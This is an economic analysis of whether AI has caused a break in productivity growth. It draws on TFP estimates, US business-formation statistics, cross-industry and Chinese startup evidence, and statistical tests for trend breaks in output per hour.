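The cautious inputs roughly match those in Daron Acemoglu's 2024 calculation. He took the 27 percent labour saving from early experiments with generative AI, and labour made up a little over half of the cost. Baslandze and colleagues report that he concluded AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years.

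The generous inputs are only illustrative, but none is absurd. A labour saving of 40 percent, for instance, is within the 21 to 56 percent range that He and colleagues cite from controlled experiments with programmers. Each generous input is at most 2.6 times its cautious counterpart, but the total is eleven times as large because the differences multiply.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also writing in 2024, got a very different answer from a similar framework, mainly because they allowed for higher values of the same inputs. Their estimates run from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a middle value of about 0.7. The lowest is practically the same as Acemoglu's. The disagreement is therefore about the inputs, and economists had very little evidence on them in 2024.

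Later estimates are no closer together. According to BMO Economics' *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add about 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, but a few months later they lowered the estimate to 1.0 to 1.2 points.

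The newer data suggest that Acemoglu's estimate of AI's reach was too low. His inputs imply that firms would use AI for about 4.6 percent of work after ten years. Workers already use it for about 20 percent of the tasks in the survey by Bick and colleagues, which is closer to the 30 percent in the generous example. The two measures differ slightly, however, because a worker may use AI for only a few minutes of a task that takes all day.

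The saving per task is much less certain. Applying Acemoglu's 14.4 percent saving to 20 percent of work would give a total gain of 2.9 percent, more than four times his estimate. But if AI saved only 4 percent of labour time, as METR measured for its new participants, the total gain would be about 0.5 percent, below his estimate even with AI applied to 20 percent of work.

The executives' answers suggest larger gains. The implied TFP gain was 0.5 percent for 2025 alone, three-quarters of what Acemoglu expected in a decade, and the executives expected another 1.5 percent in 2026. Aghion and Bunel's middle value lies between the 2025 and 2026 figures. If the true gains are even half as large as the answers imply, Acemoglu's estimate was too low. But the answers are about revenue and are too subjective to show that Aghion and Bunel were right.

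This calculation measures only a level effect, so even better inputs would not make it a test for an inflection in growth. The yearly figure also depends on how long the gain is assumed to take. The generous gain would add 1.4 percentage points a year if it were spread over five years instead of ten.

### Errors in both directions

The sum is accurate only if workers put the time AI saves into something equally valuable. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 59 percent of small-business workers who use AI said they used the time to do more or better work, while 28 percent used it to avoid overtime and 23 percent took breaks or did personal tasks. Avoiding overtime still raises output per hour, because people produce the same amount in fewer hours, but taking longer breaks during paid time does not. Even when people produce more, the extra work may be held up at a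 later stage, as it was for the GitHub developers whose releases rose far less than their commits.

Estimates of time saved can also be too high because they count work that people would not have done without AI. The developer with the 20-hour job might never have done it herself, in which case AI has not saved her 18 hours. She has gained the value of the software minus two hours of work, and that gain may be quite small if the job was not worth 20 hours to her. Epoch AI makes this point about its own estimates for software engineers, which it treats as upper limits.

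A firm's gain from AI may come at another firm's expense. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it themselves with AI. The organisation saves the price, but the supplier loses a sale, so the economy gains only to the extent that building the software takes less work than supplying it would have. Higher sales can also come at another firm's expense. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of users and products on an online retail platform. The experiments can show whether AI increases sales on that platform, but some of the extra customers might otherwise have bought from another shop.

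The sum is also too low because it starts from a fixed list of tasks, which leaves out products that nobody made before. This omission could be large. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the firms with the biggest gains were mostly those that wanted AI for new or better products and for reaching customers, while cutting costs, which is what the sum measures, mattered less.

The sum also holds each firm's organisation fixed. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, the startups all had the same AI tools, but those that had seen how others reorganised their work earned almost twice as much as the rest. Most established firms would find such changes harder, because they have old systems to replace and staff whose jobs would change. If the largest gains go to companies that build their work around AI from the start, a survey of existing firms will miss many of those gains, and the first sign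 of them may be a rise in the number of new firms.

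## New business formation

Stripe's leaders based their claim of an inflection largely on a steep rise in the number of new firms. But founding a firm takes several steps, and US statistics cover the first quickly and the later ones slowly or not at all. The record numbers of 2026 are counts of applications for a tax number, and the Census Bureau expects only a small share of them to lead to a business with employees.

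### From a tax form to a payroll

A US business needs an employer identification number before it can pay staff. Many founders who don't plan to hire also apply for one, because it helps them open a business bank account or deal with other companies. The Census Bureau receives these applications from the Internal Revenue Service, removes those filed for purposes such as trusts and estates, and publishes a monthly count. The applicants range from businesses that already have customers to founders with little more than an idea.

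The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* defines an application as "high-propensity" if it resembles those that often led to a payroll in the past. It may come from a corporation, mention plans to hire, or belong to certain industries, such as restaurants. Applications with planned wages are the subset of these that give a date for the first wages. A new firm becomes an employer when it first owes payroll tax.

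The table follows the October 2026 applications through these steps. The totals and the projection appear in Market Business News' *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*, and the two rows between them appear in Trading Center's Italian article *Nuove imprese negli Stati Uniti, domande in calo del 6% a ottobre*.

| Step | October 2026 | Share of applications | Basis |
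|---|---|---|---|
| Business application | 501,609 | 100 percent | Count |
| High-propensity application | 144,314 | 28.8 percent | Count, sorted by the details on the form |
| Application with planned wages | 34,131 | 6.8 percent | Count, sorted by the details on the form |
| First payroll within four quarters | 27,867 | 5.6 percent | Projection |
| Survival and growth | Unknown | Unknown | Other records, years later |

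The bureau therefore expects about one application in eighteen to lead to a payroll within a year. Trading Center points out that this share does not measure success, because a consultant can serve clients and earn a living for years without hiring anyone. Some founders also hire later, so the projected share for applications from June 2026 rises from 5.6 percent within four quarters to 7.7 percent within eight.

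The bureau makes these projections with a model that links details on past application forms to what the applicants later did. As of June 2026, its records of actual hiring within four quarters covered applications only through December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and every later figure was a projection. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics*, the bureau made its annual update to the series in November 2026. The update may have added another year of hiring records, but these would still not cover the growth in applications during 2025 and 2026.

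This limits what the projections can show about AI. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 new consulting firms used to hire someone within a year, and AI now lets half of those manage without staff. A model based on the old pattern will keep predicting 60 until payroll records show the number is 30. If the records arrive with the same delay as now, the bureau will not know how many of October's applicants hired within a year until about the end of 2029.

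Statistics on business formation track new businesses only until their first payroll. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, notes that research on the survival and growth of new firms in AI-exposed industries will have to wait for confidential Census records that follow individual firms.

### More applications but fewer planned hires

Americans filed 3.23 million business applications in the first half of 2026, a record for those months and 12.1 percent more than a year earlier, according to Business Report's *America's startup boom is real, but it's not creating as many jobs*. Applications with planned wages fell 18.6 percent over the same period. The monthly counts in the Census Bureau's *Business Applications with Planned Wages* (2026) add up to the same fall, from 284,449 to 231,434.

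Seasonal adjustment changes both rates but not the contrast between them. Adjusted total applications rise nearly 17 percent to about 3.1 million, the same figures Mahoning Matters (2026) gives, while applications with planned wages fall 15.4 percent.

The decline in planned hiring began long before generative AI. Applications with planned wages fell from about 77,000 a month in 2006 to about 50,000 in October 2022, according to the Census Bureau's adjusted series. The October 2026 figure of 34,131 is the lowest since the series began in 2004, apart from March and April 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the economy.

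Yet the bureau projects that applications from early 2026 will produce 14.9 percent more employers than those from early 2025. This projection could be right, since it uses more information than the date founders plan to start paying wages. But it depends on founders who file similar applications hiring about as often as they used to, and AI may have changed that. Until payroll records are available, founders' own plans are at least as good a guide to how many will hire.

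Even if the projection is right, the number of new employers has grown far less than the number of applications. *Application Accepted* (O'Trakoun, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article, gives averages by industry for 2010 to 2019 that add up to about 241,000 applications a month. According to Finder, an average of 10.2 percent of applications since 2005 were expected to lead to a payroll within four quarters. If that share held in the 2010s, those applications led to about 25,000 new employers a month. Applications have since doubled, but the projection for October 2026 is only about 13 percent above that rough figure.

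Monthly changes in the total can also be misleading. In July 2026 applications rose by 8.1 percent, or about 43,000, but the Census Bureau expected the increase to produce only about 200 more employers. By August the total was back near its June level. Retail applications are especially volatile. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* reports that they fell by 29.7 percent in one month, more than the entire fall in the national total.

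The Census Bureau doubts that online shops are a good sign of future hiring, and in early 2026 it removed applications associated with internet sales from the high-propensity series. It revised the earlier years too, but anyone who compares an old release with a new one will see a sudden drop caused by the change in definition.

National figures give little support to Stripe's choice of January 1, 2026 as the turning point. O'Trakoun reports that the four-week average of weekly applications rose from about 80,000 in early 2025 to nearly 130,000 in December, then fell to about 110,000 by the end of February. The Census Bureau (2025) initially reported 535,041 applications for November 2025, and the monthly total was lower in October 2026. The first half of 2026 looks so strong partly because it is compared with a weak early 2025.

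A jump in early January may also partly reflect delayed applications, because the tax authority's online application system was down from December 30 to January 5. Some founders who would have applied in the last days of 2025 had to wait until the new year. Stripe's chart may still be accurate for Stripe. Its customers take payments online, and it may be winning a larger share of new firms.

### Whether AI-exposed industries gain more firms

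Economists compare the number of new firms across industries with different levels of AI exposure, because a national total cannot show what caused an increase. Exposure is an index of how much of an industry's work AI can do or is doing. If AI makes it easier to start a business, the number of new firms should grow most in highly exposed industries.

Gallacher compared applications in October 2022, the last month before ChatGPT, with those in March 2026 for 19 broad sectors. His exposure index runs from −2.0 for agriculture to 2.0 for finance. Each additional point of exposure went with about 15 percentage points more growth in applications. Applications grew by 46 percent in professional services, a highly exposed sector that includes law, accounting and consulting, and by 7 percent in construction, which has low exposure. But they also grew by only 7 percent in finance, the most exposed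 sector.

The timing fits an effect of AI fairly well. Before ChatGPT's release, new business applications in sectors more and less exposed to AI followed similar trends. A small gap opened in early 2023 and faded within a year. It reappeared in spring 2024 and widened until the data ended in March 2026, a period when AI tools improved a great deal.

The result is much less clear when Gallacher divides the economy into 83 narrower industries. When all industries are weighted equally, each additional point of exposure is associated with only 3.9 percentage points more growth, and the margin of error includes zero. When industries are weighted by their number of applications, the figure returns to 11.3 points.

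There is a good argument for giving larger industries more weight, because a few extra applications can produce a huge percentage change in an industry as small as pipeline transport. But the weighted result depends on a few large industries, and anything else that helped them would look like an effect of AI. Professional services account for about 41 percent of the total increase across Gallacher's 19 sectors.

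Gallacher also repeated the 19-sector comparison for applications with planned wages. More exposed sectors again did better, but here that meant a smaller decline. The fitted decline is about 28 percent for a sector with zero exposure and about 5 percent for finance.

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, find a larger effect with a different method. They measured each industry's exposure to AI by the tasks people used Anthropic's Claude for in December 2024, then compared how the more exposed and less exposed halves of industries changed after generative AI tools spread in late 2022. In Census data on broad sectors, business applications rose 3.8 percent more in the more exposed half. In a commercial database that covers much narrower industries from 2020 to 2024, the number of new firms rose over 20 percent more.

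Both figures are differences between industries, so neither measures growth in the national total. If the number of new firms rose from 100 to 115 in exposed industries and fell from 100 to 95 in the others, exposed industries would gain 21 percent relative to the others, but the total would rise by only 5 percent.

Exposure was measured in late 2024, and a boom in new firms could itself have increased an industry's use of AI by then. This probably does not explain much of the result, because industries rank similarly in two older indices that do not rely on Claude's users.

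Bena and colleagues also looked for direct signs of AI in the new firms, using AI tools to search company websites and other public sources. Of the startups founded in 2023 or later that they could classify, 42.8 percent sold products or services that depend on generative AI, so AI probably contributed to the increase. But most startups had too little public information to classify, and firms that sell AI products have a reason to advertise it, so this figure may overstate the share among all startups. Almost all the AI firms relied at least partly on other companies' models, so their costs and prospects depend on those suppliers.

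Bena and colleagues found that the increase in new firms came from those with fewer employees than was typical for their industry. They found no increase in larger entrants. In a separate sample of mostly technology startups, firms in fields exposed to AI had nearly 25 percent fewer employees at the end of their founding year than they would have had if the earlier pattern had continued.

Even so, employment in firms less than two years old rose by 7.4 percent in exposed industries relative to the others, and average pay in those firms rose by about 5 percent. The 7.4 percent figure comes from official employment records that cover the whole country, so it is a better guide to jobs than the 25 percent drop in employees per firm, which applies only to the startup sample. This difference in coverage explains why employment rose, even though 20 percent more firms with 25 percent fewer employees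 each would employ 10 percent fewer people. Employment in older firms did not change significantly.

### Evidence from China

China's detailed records of where each new firm registers allow a finer comparison. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, used more than 12 million registrations from 2021 to 2024 and divided the country into 166,156 areas of about 5 square kilometres. They treated an area as rich in AI skills if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, and compared these areas with others in the same city before and after the release of ChatGPT.

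Areas rich in AI skills gained about five more new firms per quarter than other areas. Nationwide, this comes to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0 percent of all new firms after ChatGPT's release. The whole increase came from firms with less than 1 million yuan in registered capital, and the number of larger new firms fell. Founders were also more likely to be starting their first business.

China lifted most of its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, around the time ChatGPT was released, and districts full of technology companies might have recovered faster than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to AI. Cai and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the comparison with patents unrelated to AI. Districts with many such patents should also have benefited from reopening, but most of the effect disappeared.

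The 6.0 percent figure is less certain than the finding that some areas gained more than others, because it counts every extra firm in an AI-skilled area as an addition to the national total. The figure is too high if some founders merely chose a technology district over another part of the same city, and too low if AI also helped founders in the comparison areas.

### Other reasons for the surge

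The pandemic explains much of the high level of US business applications. They totalled 5.08 million in 2022, or about 424,000 a month, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Applications* (2026), which was already 76 percent above the average of the 2010s. ChatGPT arrived only at the end of that year, so about two-thirds of the rise between the 2010s and the first half of 2026 took place before generative AI could have had much effect. O'Trakoun's figures also show that applications in construction and in hotels and restaurants have roughly doubled since the 2010s, though AI can do little of the work in either.

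This leaves the rise since 2022, for which remote work is the hardest alternative explanation to AI to rule out. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly done on computers, as are the tasks that AI can help with. Across Gallacher's 19 sectors, the correlation between AI exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.91, where 1 means they move exactly together. With so few sectors, no statistical method can reliably separate their effects.

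The narrower industries allow a better test. When Gallacher includes both AI exposure and suitability for remote work, applications still grow much faster in industries suited to remote work, but the estimated effect of AI exposure turns negative and is no longer statistically significant. He replies that suitability for remote work is almost a by-product of AI exposure, so controlling for it removes part of the effect he wants to measure. This is a fair objection, but it also means that his data cannot show how much of the faster growth is due to AI.

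The timing is stronger evidence for AI. Remote work spread in 2020, but the gap between sectors widened from 2024. Remote work may have had a delayed effect, since people can take years to leave a job and start a firm, but anyone making that argument would still have to explain why the gap grew just as AI tools became more capable.

A change in tax rules may also have led some small online sellers to register as businesses. In 2021 Congress voted to make payment platforms report much smaller sellers to the tax authority, but the authority postponed most of the change and Congress restored the old threshold in 2025. If the rule had been driving registrations, they should have slowed after that. The rule also would not explain why applications grew more in exposed sectors, because retail has almost exactly average exposure and its applications rose by only 10 percent between October 2022 and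 March 2026.

People may also start businesses because they cannot find jobs, which would fit the combination of more applications and fewer planned hires. Bena and colleagues tested this explanation by tracing startup founders' careers. Founders in exposed industries had come from companies that were adding staff, earned about as much as other founders, and did not appear to take a pay cut when they left. They seem to have been pursuing an opportunity rather than struggling to find work.

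This is good evidence about the founders whom Bena and colleagues could trace, but those founders were unusual. Their firms appeared in a database of innovative startups, and only about a third of those firms had founders with matching career profiles. Someone who registers as a freelance designer after months of unsuccessful job applications would probably not be in the sample.

AI could itself cause this kind of entry. If companies hire fewer designers because of AI and the designers go freelance, the number of new firms in an exposed industry will rise even though starting a firm has become no easier or more rewarding. A link between AI exposure and new firms could therefore arise because AI creates business opportunities or because it reduces job opportunities.

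### What one-person firms add to growth

According to Business Report, critics of the startup boom, such as Ed Elson of the podcast Prof G Markets, argue that many business applications are for hobbies, side projects or people working alone. Others reply that a business can be valuable without employees and that many founders want to stay small. Both points are right, but they don't establish how much such firms contribute to economic growth.

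Whether a new business adds to economic output depends on what the founder would have done otherwise. A designer who produces $80,000 of work a year at an agency might leave and produce the same amount on her own. The number of businesses rises by one, but the economy's output does not change. If AI handles her accounts and marketing and she now produces $120,000, output rises by $40,000, but the count of business applications is the same in both cases.

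On very generous assumptions, the surge in business applications would add roughly 0.17 percentage points to annual US growth. In the first half of 2026, Americans filed about half a million more applications than a year earlier, or a million a year. Suppose every extra application became a lasting one-person business and each owner produced $50,000 a year more than before. The total would be $50 billion, or about 0.17 percent of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. Growth would stay higher by that amount for as long as the extra million firms kept arriving each year.

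That would be a useful gain, but it is far below any threshold for a transformative change in growth. The true figure must be much smaller, because many applicants never start trading. One-person firms could contribute more only if their owners became many times as productive as they had been as employees, or if some of the firms grew large.

### What would count as an inflection

Better evidence would start with a lasting rise in the number of firms that hire, measured from payroll records. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' data on new business establishments are available sooner than the Census Bureau's counts of first payrolls. O'Trakoun finds that new establishments have historically moved closely with business applications, and he expects the recent surge in applications to produce new businesses too. But his data ended in the second quarter of 2025, before most of the surge, and the relationship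 may have weakened because so few applicants now plan to hire.

The number of fast-growing young firms matters more than the total number of new firms. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, the top tenth of startups had the largest revenue gains, and a few such firms could outweigh thousands of freelancers. The evidence so far is mixed. Bena and colleagues found no increase in entrants of above-typical size, but a firm that starts small can still grow quickly. They also cite research by Gupta and colleagues, which found that existing high-growth startups exposed to generative AI had 3 percent fewer workers but expanded and raised money faster.

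This result shows why counts of employers and employees may become less informative. If AI lets firms grow without hiring, growth could accelerate while the number of new employers stays flat. Sales would be a better measure of a young firm's growth, though some may come at the expense of older firms.

The most important evidence would therefore be rising productivity among new firms. Suppose a new company of ten people using AI does the work of an established firm with fifty employees, and the older firm closes. The number of employers stays the same, and employment in the industry falls by forty. The economy gains only once those forty people find other productive work, but the new firm's output per hour is immediately five times the old firm's, which raises the industry's average. If enough new firms did this, measured national productivity would also rise.

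## Whether productivity statistics show a break in trend

Productivity gains inside firms should eventually appear in the official measure of output per hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes this figure every quarter for the nonfarm business sector, which produces about 76 percent of GDP and excludes farms, government, non-profit organisations and households.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 5 November that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Output grew by 3.7 percent and hours by 0.1 percent (The Tribune, 2026). An annualised rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace lasted a year, so the actual gain over the three months was about 0.9 percent. Growth over the whole year was 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). The bureau also raised its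 figures for annual productivity growth from 3.0 to 3.2 percent for 2024 and from 2.1 to 2.3 percent for 2025.

The third-quarter productivity figure will probably rise. On 25 November the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). If the whole revision belongs to nonfarm businesses, their productivity grew at about 4.8 percent in the quarter and 2.4 percent over the year. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes some of the extra output to new estimates of software prices. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the September job gain was revised from 60,000 to 3,000. That will change the estimate of hours worked,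 but only slightly, because the economy has roughly 160 million jobs. The revised productivity figure had not been published by early December.

### How the choice of window changes the picture

The same series can support very different stories, depending on where the analyst starts and stops.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 1972 | 2.9 percent |
| 1973 to 1996 | 1.5 percent |
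| About 1997 to 2006 | 2.9 percent |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 percent |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 percent |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.6 percent |
| Second and third quarters of 2025 | 4.7 percent |
| The three quarters after that | 1.3 percent |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 percent |

The first three rows come from the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025). The figures for early 2023 to mid-2026, and for the shorter periods in 2025 and 2026 below them, are calculated from data in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September.

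The Bureau of Labor Statistics compares labor productivity growth across business cycles, and the rate has risen from 1.5 percent a year in the last cycle to 2.2 percent in the current one. That is an improvement on the 2010s, but the average since 1947 is 2.1 percent, so growth has only returned to its long-run average. The current cycle also began at the end of 2019, and 12 of its 27 quarters had passed before ChatGPT was released.

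The timing of the rise in productivity growth fits AI better if the cycle is split at early 2023. The September data imply productivity growth of about 1.6 percent a year from the end of 2019 to early 2023 and 2.6 percent a year from then to mid-2026. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* gives a similar rate of 2.7 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025.

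However, measuring from early 2023 makes productivity growth look stronger. US productivity tends to rise temporarily in recessions and then return to its trend, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Economic Letter Video* (2024), and it followed this pattern in the pandemic. Starting in early 2023 leaves out both the surge and the slowdown that followed it.

Part of the pandemic surge in measured productivity came from a change in who was working. If a restaurant worker produces $30 an hour and a programmer $90, their average is $60. If the restaurant closes, the average jumps to $90 even though nobody has become more productive. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) describes research that tracked 17 industries and found that such shifts made official productivity growth much too high in the second quarter of 2020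 and too low in the third.

Measured productivity growth also depends on the sector chosen. In the year to mid-2026, output per hour rose 2.2 percent in nonfarm business, 3.1 percent in nonfinancial corporations and 1.1 percent in manufacturing.

The claim that productivity growth doubled in 2025 is based on comparing a single year with a slow decade. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated growth of 2.7 percent for 2025, against an average of 1.4 percent over the previous ten years, according to Fortune (2026). The official figure is now 2.3 percent, about two-thirds higher than that average. Brynjolfsson said it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a new trend.

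### How much the figures change after publication

Anyone looking for a break in the latest quarters has to work with provisional numbers.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 percent | 1.6 percent |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3 percent | 0.8 percent |
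| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 percent | 2.1 percent |

The bureau estimated productivity growth for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8 percent in May, cut the estimate to 0.3 percent in June, as Quartz (2026) reported, and had raised it back to 0.8 percent by September.

Annual growth rates are steadier, but they also get revised. Batten reported productivity growth of 1.9 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025, and by September 2026 the official figure for the same period was 2.5 percent. The main reason was a March 2026 revision, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked, but not output, for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. That revision and a new quarter of data raised average growth in the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

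Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, raises the possibility that that revision removed hours people actually worked. Many firms include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to the bureau, but state unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers, leave them out. The bureau uses those state reports to correct its job counts, so the correction would have removed some of these workers' hours if more of them were missing from the reports in 2024 and 2025. Each 0.1 percentage point that this takes off annual growth in hours adds about 0.1 point to measured productivity growth. Fleming has no estimate of the effect's size.

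### How long a lasting rise takes to show

Quarterly productivity growth would be noisy even if it were measured perfectly, because strikes, storms and shifts in trade move output per hour from one quarter to the next. In the ten quarters from early 2024 to mid-2026, growth ranged from −0.9 to 5.2 percent, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2.0 percentage points.

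An average over many quarters is less noisy than a single quarter. Its standard error, the typical gap between the measured average and the true one, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of quarters. Economists usually want a change to be at least two standard errors in size before they believe it. The number of quarters needed is therefore:

quarters = (2 × standard deviation ÷ rise in growth)²

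For a rise of one point, this gives (2 × 2 ÷ 1)² = 16 quarters, or four years. But because ten quarters are a small sample, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 1.3 to 3.6 points. The table therefore also shows the result for a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Lasting rise in growth | Wait if the standard deviation is 2 points | Wait if it is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 400 years | 900 years |
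| 0.5 points | 16 years | 36 years |
| 1 point | 4 years | 9 years |
| 2 points | 1 year | 2 years and a quarter |
| 8 points | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |

The Congressional Budget Office assumes AI will add about 0.1 percentage points to TFP growth. Even if that forecast is right, nobody will ever be able to confirm it from this series. A rise of eight points, which would put growth near 10 percent, would be hard to miss in the first quarterly release.

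The waits in the table are too short to detect small changes reliably. A one-point rise that lasted 16 quarters would have only an even chance of passing the test, because random variation can hide it. An economist would need about 32 quarters for a four-in-five chance.

The formula also assumes that the old growth rate is known exactly, but economists have to estimate it from noisy data. If they estimate it from the 48 quarters from 2007 to 2019, detecting a one-point rise takes 24 quarters instead of 16 when the standard deviation is 2, and 144 instead of 36 when it is 3.

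Serial correlation, where one quarter's growth helps to predict the next, can lengthen the wait further. It can arise when firms keep underused staff through a slump and get more from them throughout the recovery. Four strong quarters in a row are then partly the same event counted four times. If the correlation between neighbouring quarters is 0.3, the wait grows from 16 quarters to 30. In the ten recent quarters the correlation is close to zero, though again the sample is too small to rely on.

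In 2024, 2025 and 2026, growth was faster in the third quarter (3.7, 5.2 and 3.6 percent) than in the first (0.2, −0.9 and 0.8 percent). The bureau adjusts the data to remove seasonal swings, so this may be a coincidence. But if the adjustment is incomplete, part of the jump to 3.6 percent in the latest quarter was seasonal. That possibility is a good reason to prefer the 2.1 percent for the full year.

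The recent pickup is close to the limit of what this method can detect. Average growth in the current cycle is 0.7 points higher than in the previous one. That is about 1.5 standard errors if the standard deviation is 2, but fewer in reality because the pandemic quarters were far more volatile. Growth since early 2023 is 2.6 percent, which is 1.1 points higher than in the previous cycle, or about 1.8 standard errors. The strong third quarter and the November revisions raise that to about two.

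### Searching for the date of a break

Analysts chose early 2023 as the break date after seeing that growth had picked up, so a difference of two standard errors is not enough to show a break, as it would be if they had chosen the date in advance. Searching through enough dates will turn up a large difference even in a series with no break.

Structural-break tests correct for choosing the break date after seeing the data. They compare average growth before and after every possible date, divide each difference by its standard error, and keep the largest result. Searching many dates produces large values by chance, so the largest difference must exceed roughly three standard errors instead of two, and the pickup since 2023 does not.

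These tests are also poorly suited to finding recent breaks. An average over a few quarters is unreliable, so economists commonly exclude break dates in the first and last 15 percent of the data. In a series that starts in 1947, the last 15 percent is 12 years, so a standard test on the full record could not date a break later than 2014, even if AI had caused one.

Fleming uses a different technique, a filter that smooths the data. It puts trend growth at 2.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, compared with less than 2 percent between 2009 and 2019, which Fleming describes as an apparent revival. Such filters are weakest at the end of the series, where there are no later observations to constrain the trend, so the newest part of the trend depends heavily on the newest data. When Fleming wrote, growth over the previous year was 2.9 percent. It has since fallen to 2.1 percent, and a trend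 estimated now could well be lower.

### Regime-switching models

Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks use a method that can provide evidence about the most recent quarters. They assume that productivity growth switches between a high and a low regime, each with its own average, with a small chance of a switch in any quarter. From past data, they estimate the two averages, how often switches happen and how likely the economy is to be in each regime now. The San Francisco Fed's *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* explains that, because switches are rare, only repeated strong quarters count as a sign of a switch to the high regime.

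The Cleveland Fed puts average productivity growth at 1.3 percent in the low-growth regime and 3.0 percent in the high-growth regime. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 2 points in both, a quarter with 5.2 percent growth is 3.7 times as likely in the high regime as in the low one. Someone who had given the high regime a 10 percent chance should then raise that to 29 percent. If growth is 1.6 percent the next quarter, the probability falls to 24 percent.

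A quarter with growth of 2.15 percent, halfway between the two regimes' averages, would not change the probability. The ten quarters in the September release average 2.13 percent, so together they provide almost no evidence for either regime. In this simplified version, which ignores the chance of a switch along the way, adding the latest quarter's 3.6 percent and the upward revision to the quarter before it would raise the probability of the high-growth regime from 40 to 60 percent, so one release can change which regime looks more likely.

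The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a full version of the method to data to the end of 2025. It finds a 57 percent probability that the US economy is in a high-growth regime when it uses labour productivity, but only a 21 percent probability when it uses utilisation-adjusted TFP. The two measures have diverged since 2022 as investment in AI equipment surged, and the San Francisco Fed concludes that neither gives a strong enough signal.

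The paper also checked how the model would have performed early in the computer and internet boom. With the full data, the model shows a clear shift to high growth in the 1990s. With data only through 1997, the probabilities of high growth for 1996 and 1997 were rising but still inconclusive, and labour productivity was again more encouraging than TFP. Economists in 1997 faced even more uncertainty, because they had only preliminary figures, while the rerun used today's revised ones.

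The San Francisco Fed takes this resemblance as a reason for cautious optimism. The resemblance shows that results can be unclear even after a boom has begun. It is weaker evidence that one has begun now, because the researchers chose a comparison period that they knew had ended in a boom. The Cleveland Fed reports several cases in which early signs of a change were not followed by one, mostly around major turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession. Its model also gave ambiguous readings in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, and its 2021 data pointed to a shift that had faded by 2022. To judge how strongly today's pattern indicates a boom, one would have to count how often the same pattern appeared without a boom following.

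Using only the data available at the time, the Cleveland Fed's model would have detected the 1997 speed-up and the 2005 slowdown within about two years. It also uses wages and consumption, which tend to follow productivity in the long run. Growth differed by about 1.7 percentage points between regimes, and for a rise of that size the detection formula gives a wait of 6 to 13 quarters. If growth had moved to 3 percent in early 2023, a model of this kind should have given the shift a fairly high probability by the end of 2025. The San Francisco Fed model's 57 percent suggests a smaller shift or none, although that model uses less information and may be slower.

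Data revisions also affect these probabilities. In August 2024 the Cleveland Fed's model still placed the economy in the low-growth regime, but by November the probability of high growth was 41 percent. Only one quarter had passed, and most of the change came from the government's revision of its accounts back to 2018. The revision raised average productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year, and wage and consumption growth by somewhat more.

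Professional forecasters have not done better using their judgment. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) compares their ten-year productivity growth forecasts with what happened, and finds that the forecasts track recent growth and miss turning points. Forecasters had raised their forecast to 2.5 percent by 2004, just before growth fell to 1.3 percent, and had lowered it to 1.3 percent by 2023. A rising consensus about AI and productivity would therefore provide little evidence beyond the data it was based on.

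The high regime in these models is an average of the good periods since 1947, and the models have no regime for growth of 10 percent. Even a 100 percent probability of being in the high regime would therefore mean only that growth had returned to about 3 percent, the pace of the late 1990s.

### What quiet data can rule out

If output per hour had begun to grow at 9.5 percent a year, eight points above the rate of the 2010s, chance could not plausibly explain the measured 2.1 percent. The average over four quarters has a standard error of about 1 point, so the measured rate would be more than seven standard errors too low. Even if quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured rate would be almost five standard errors too low.

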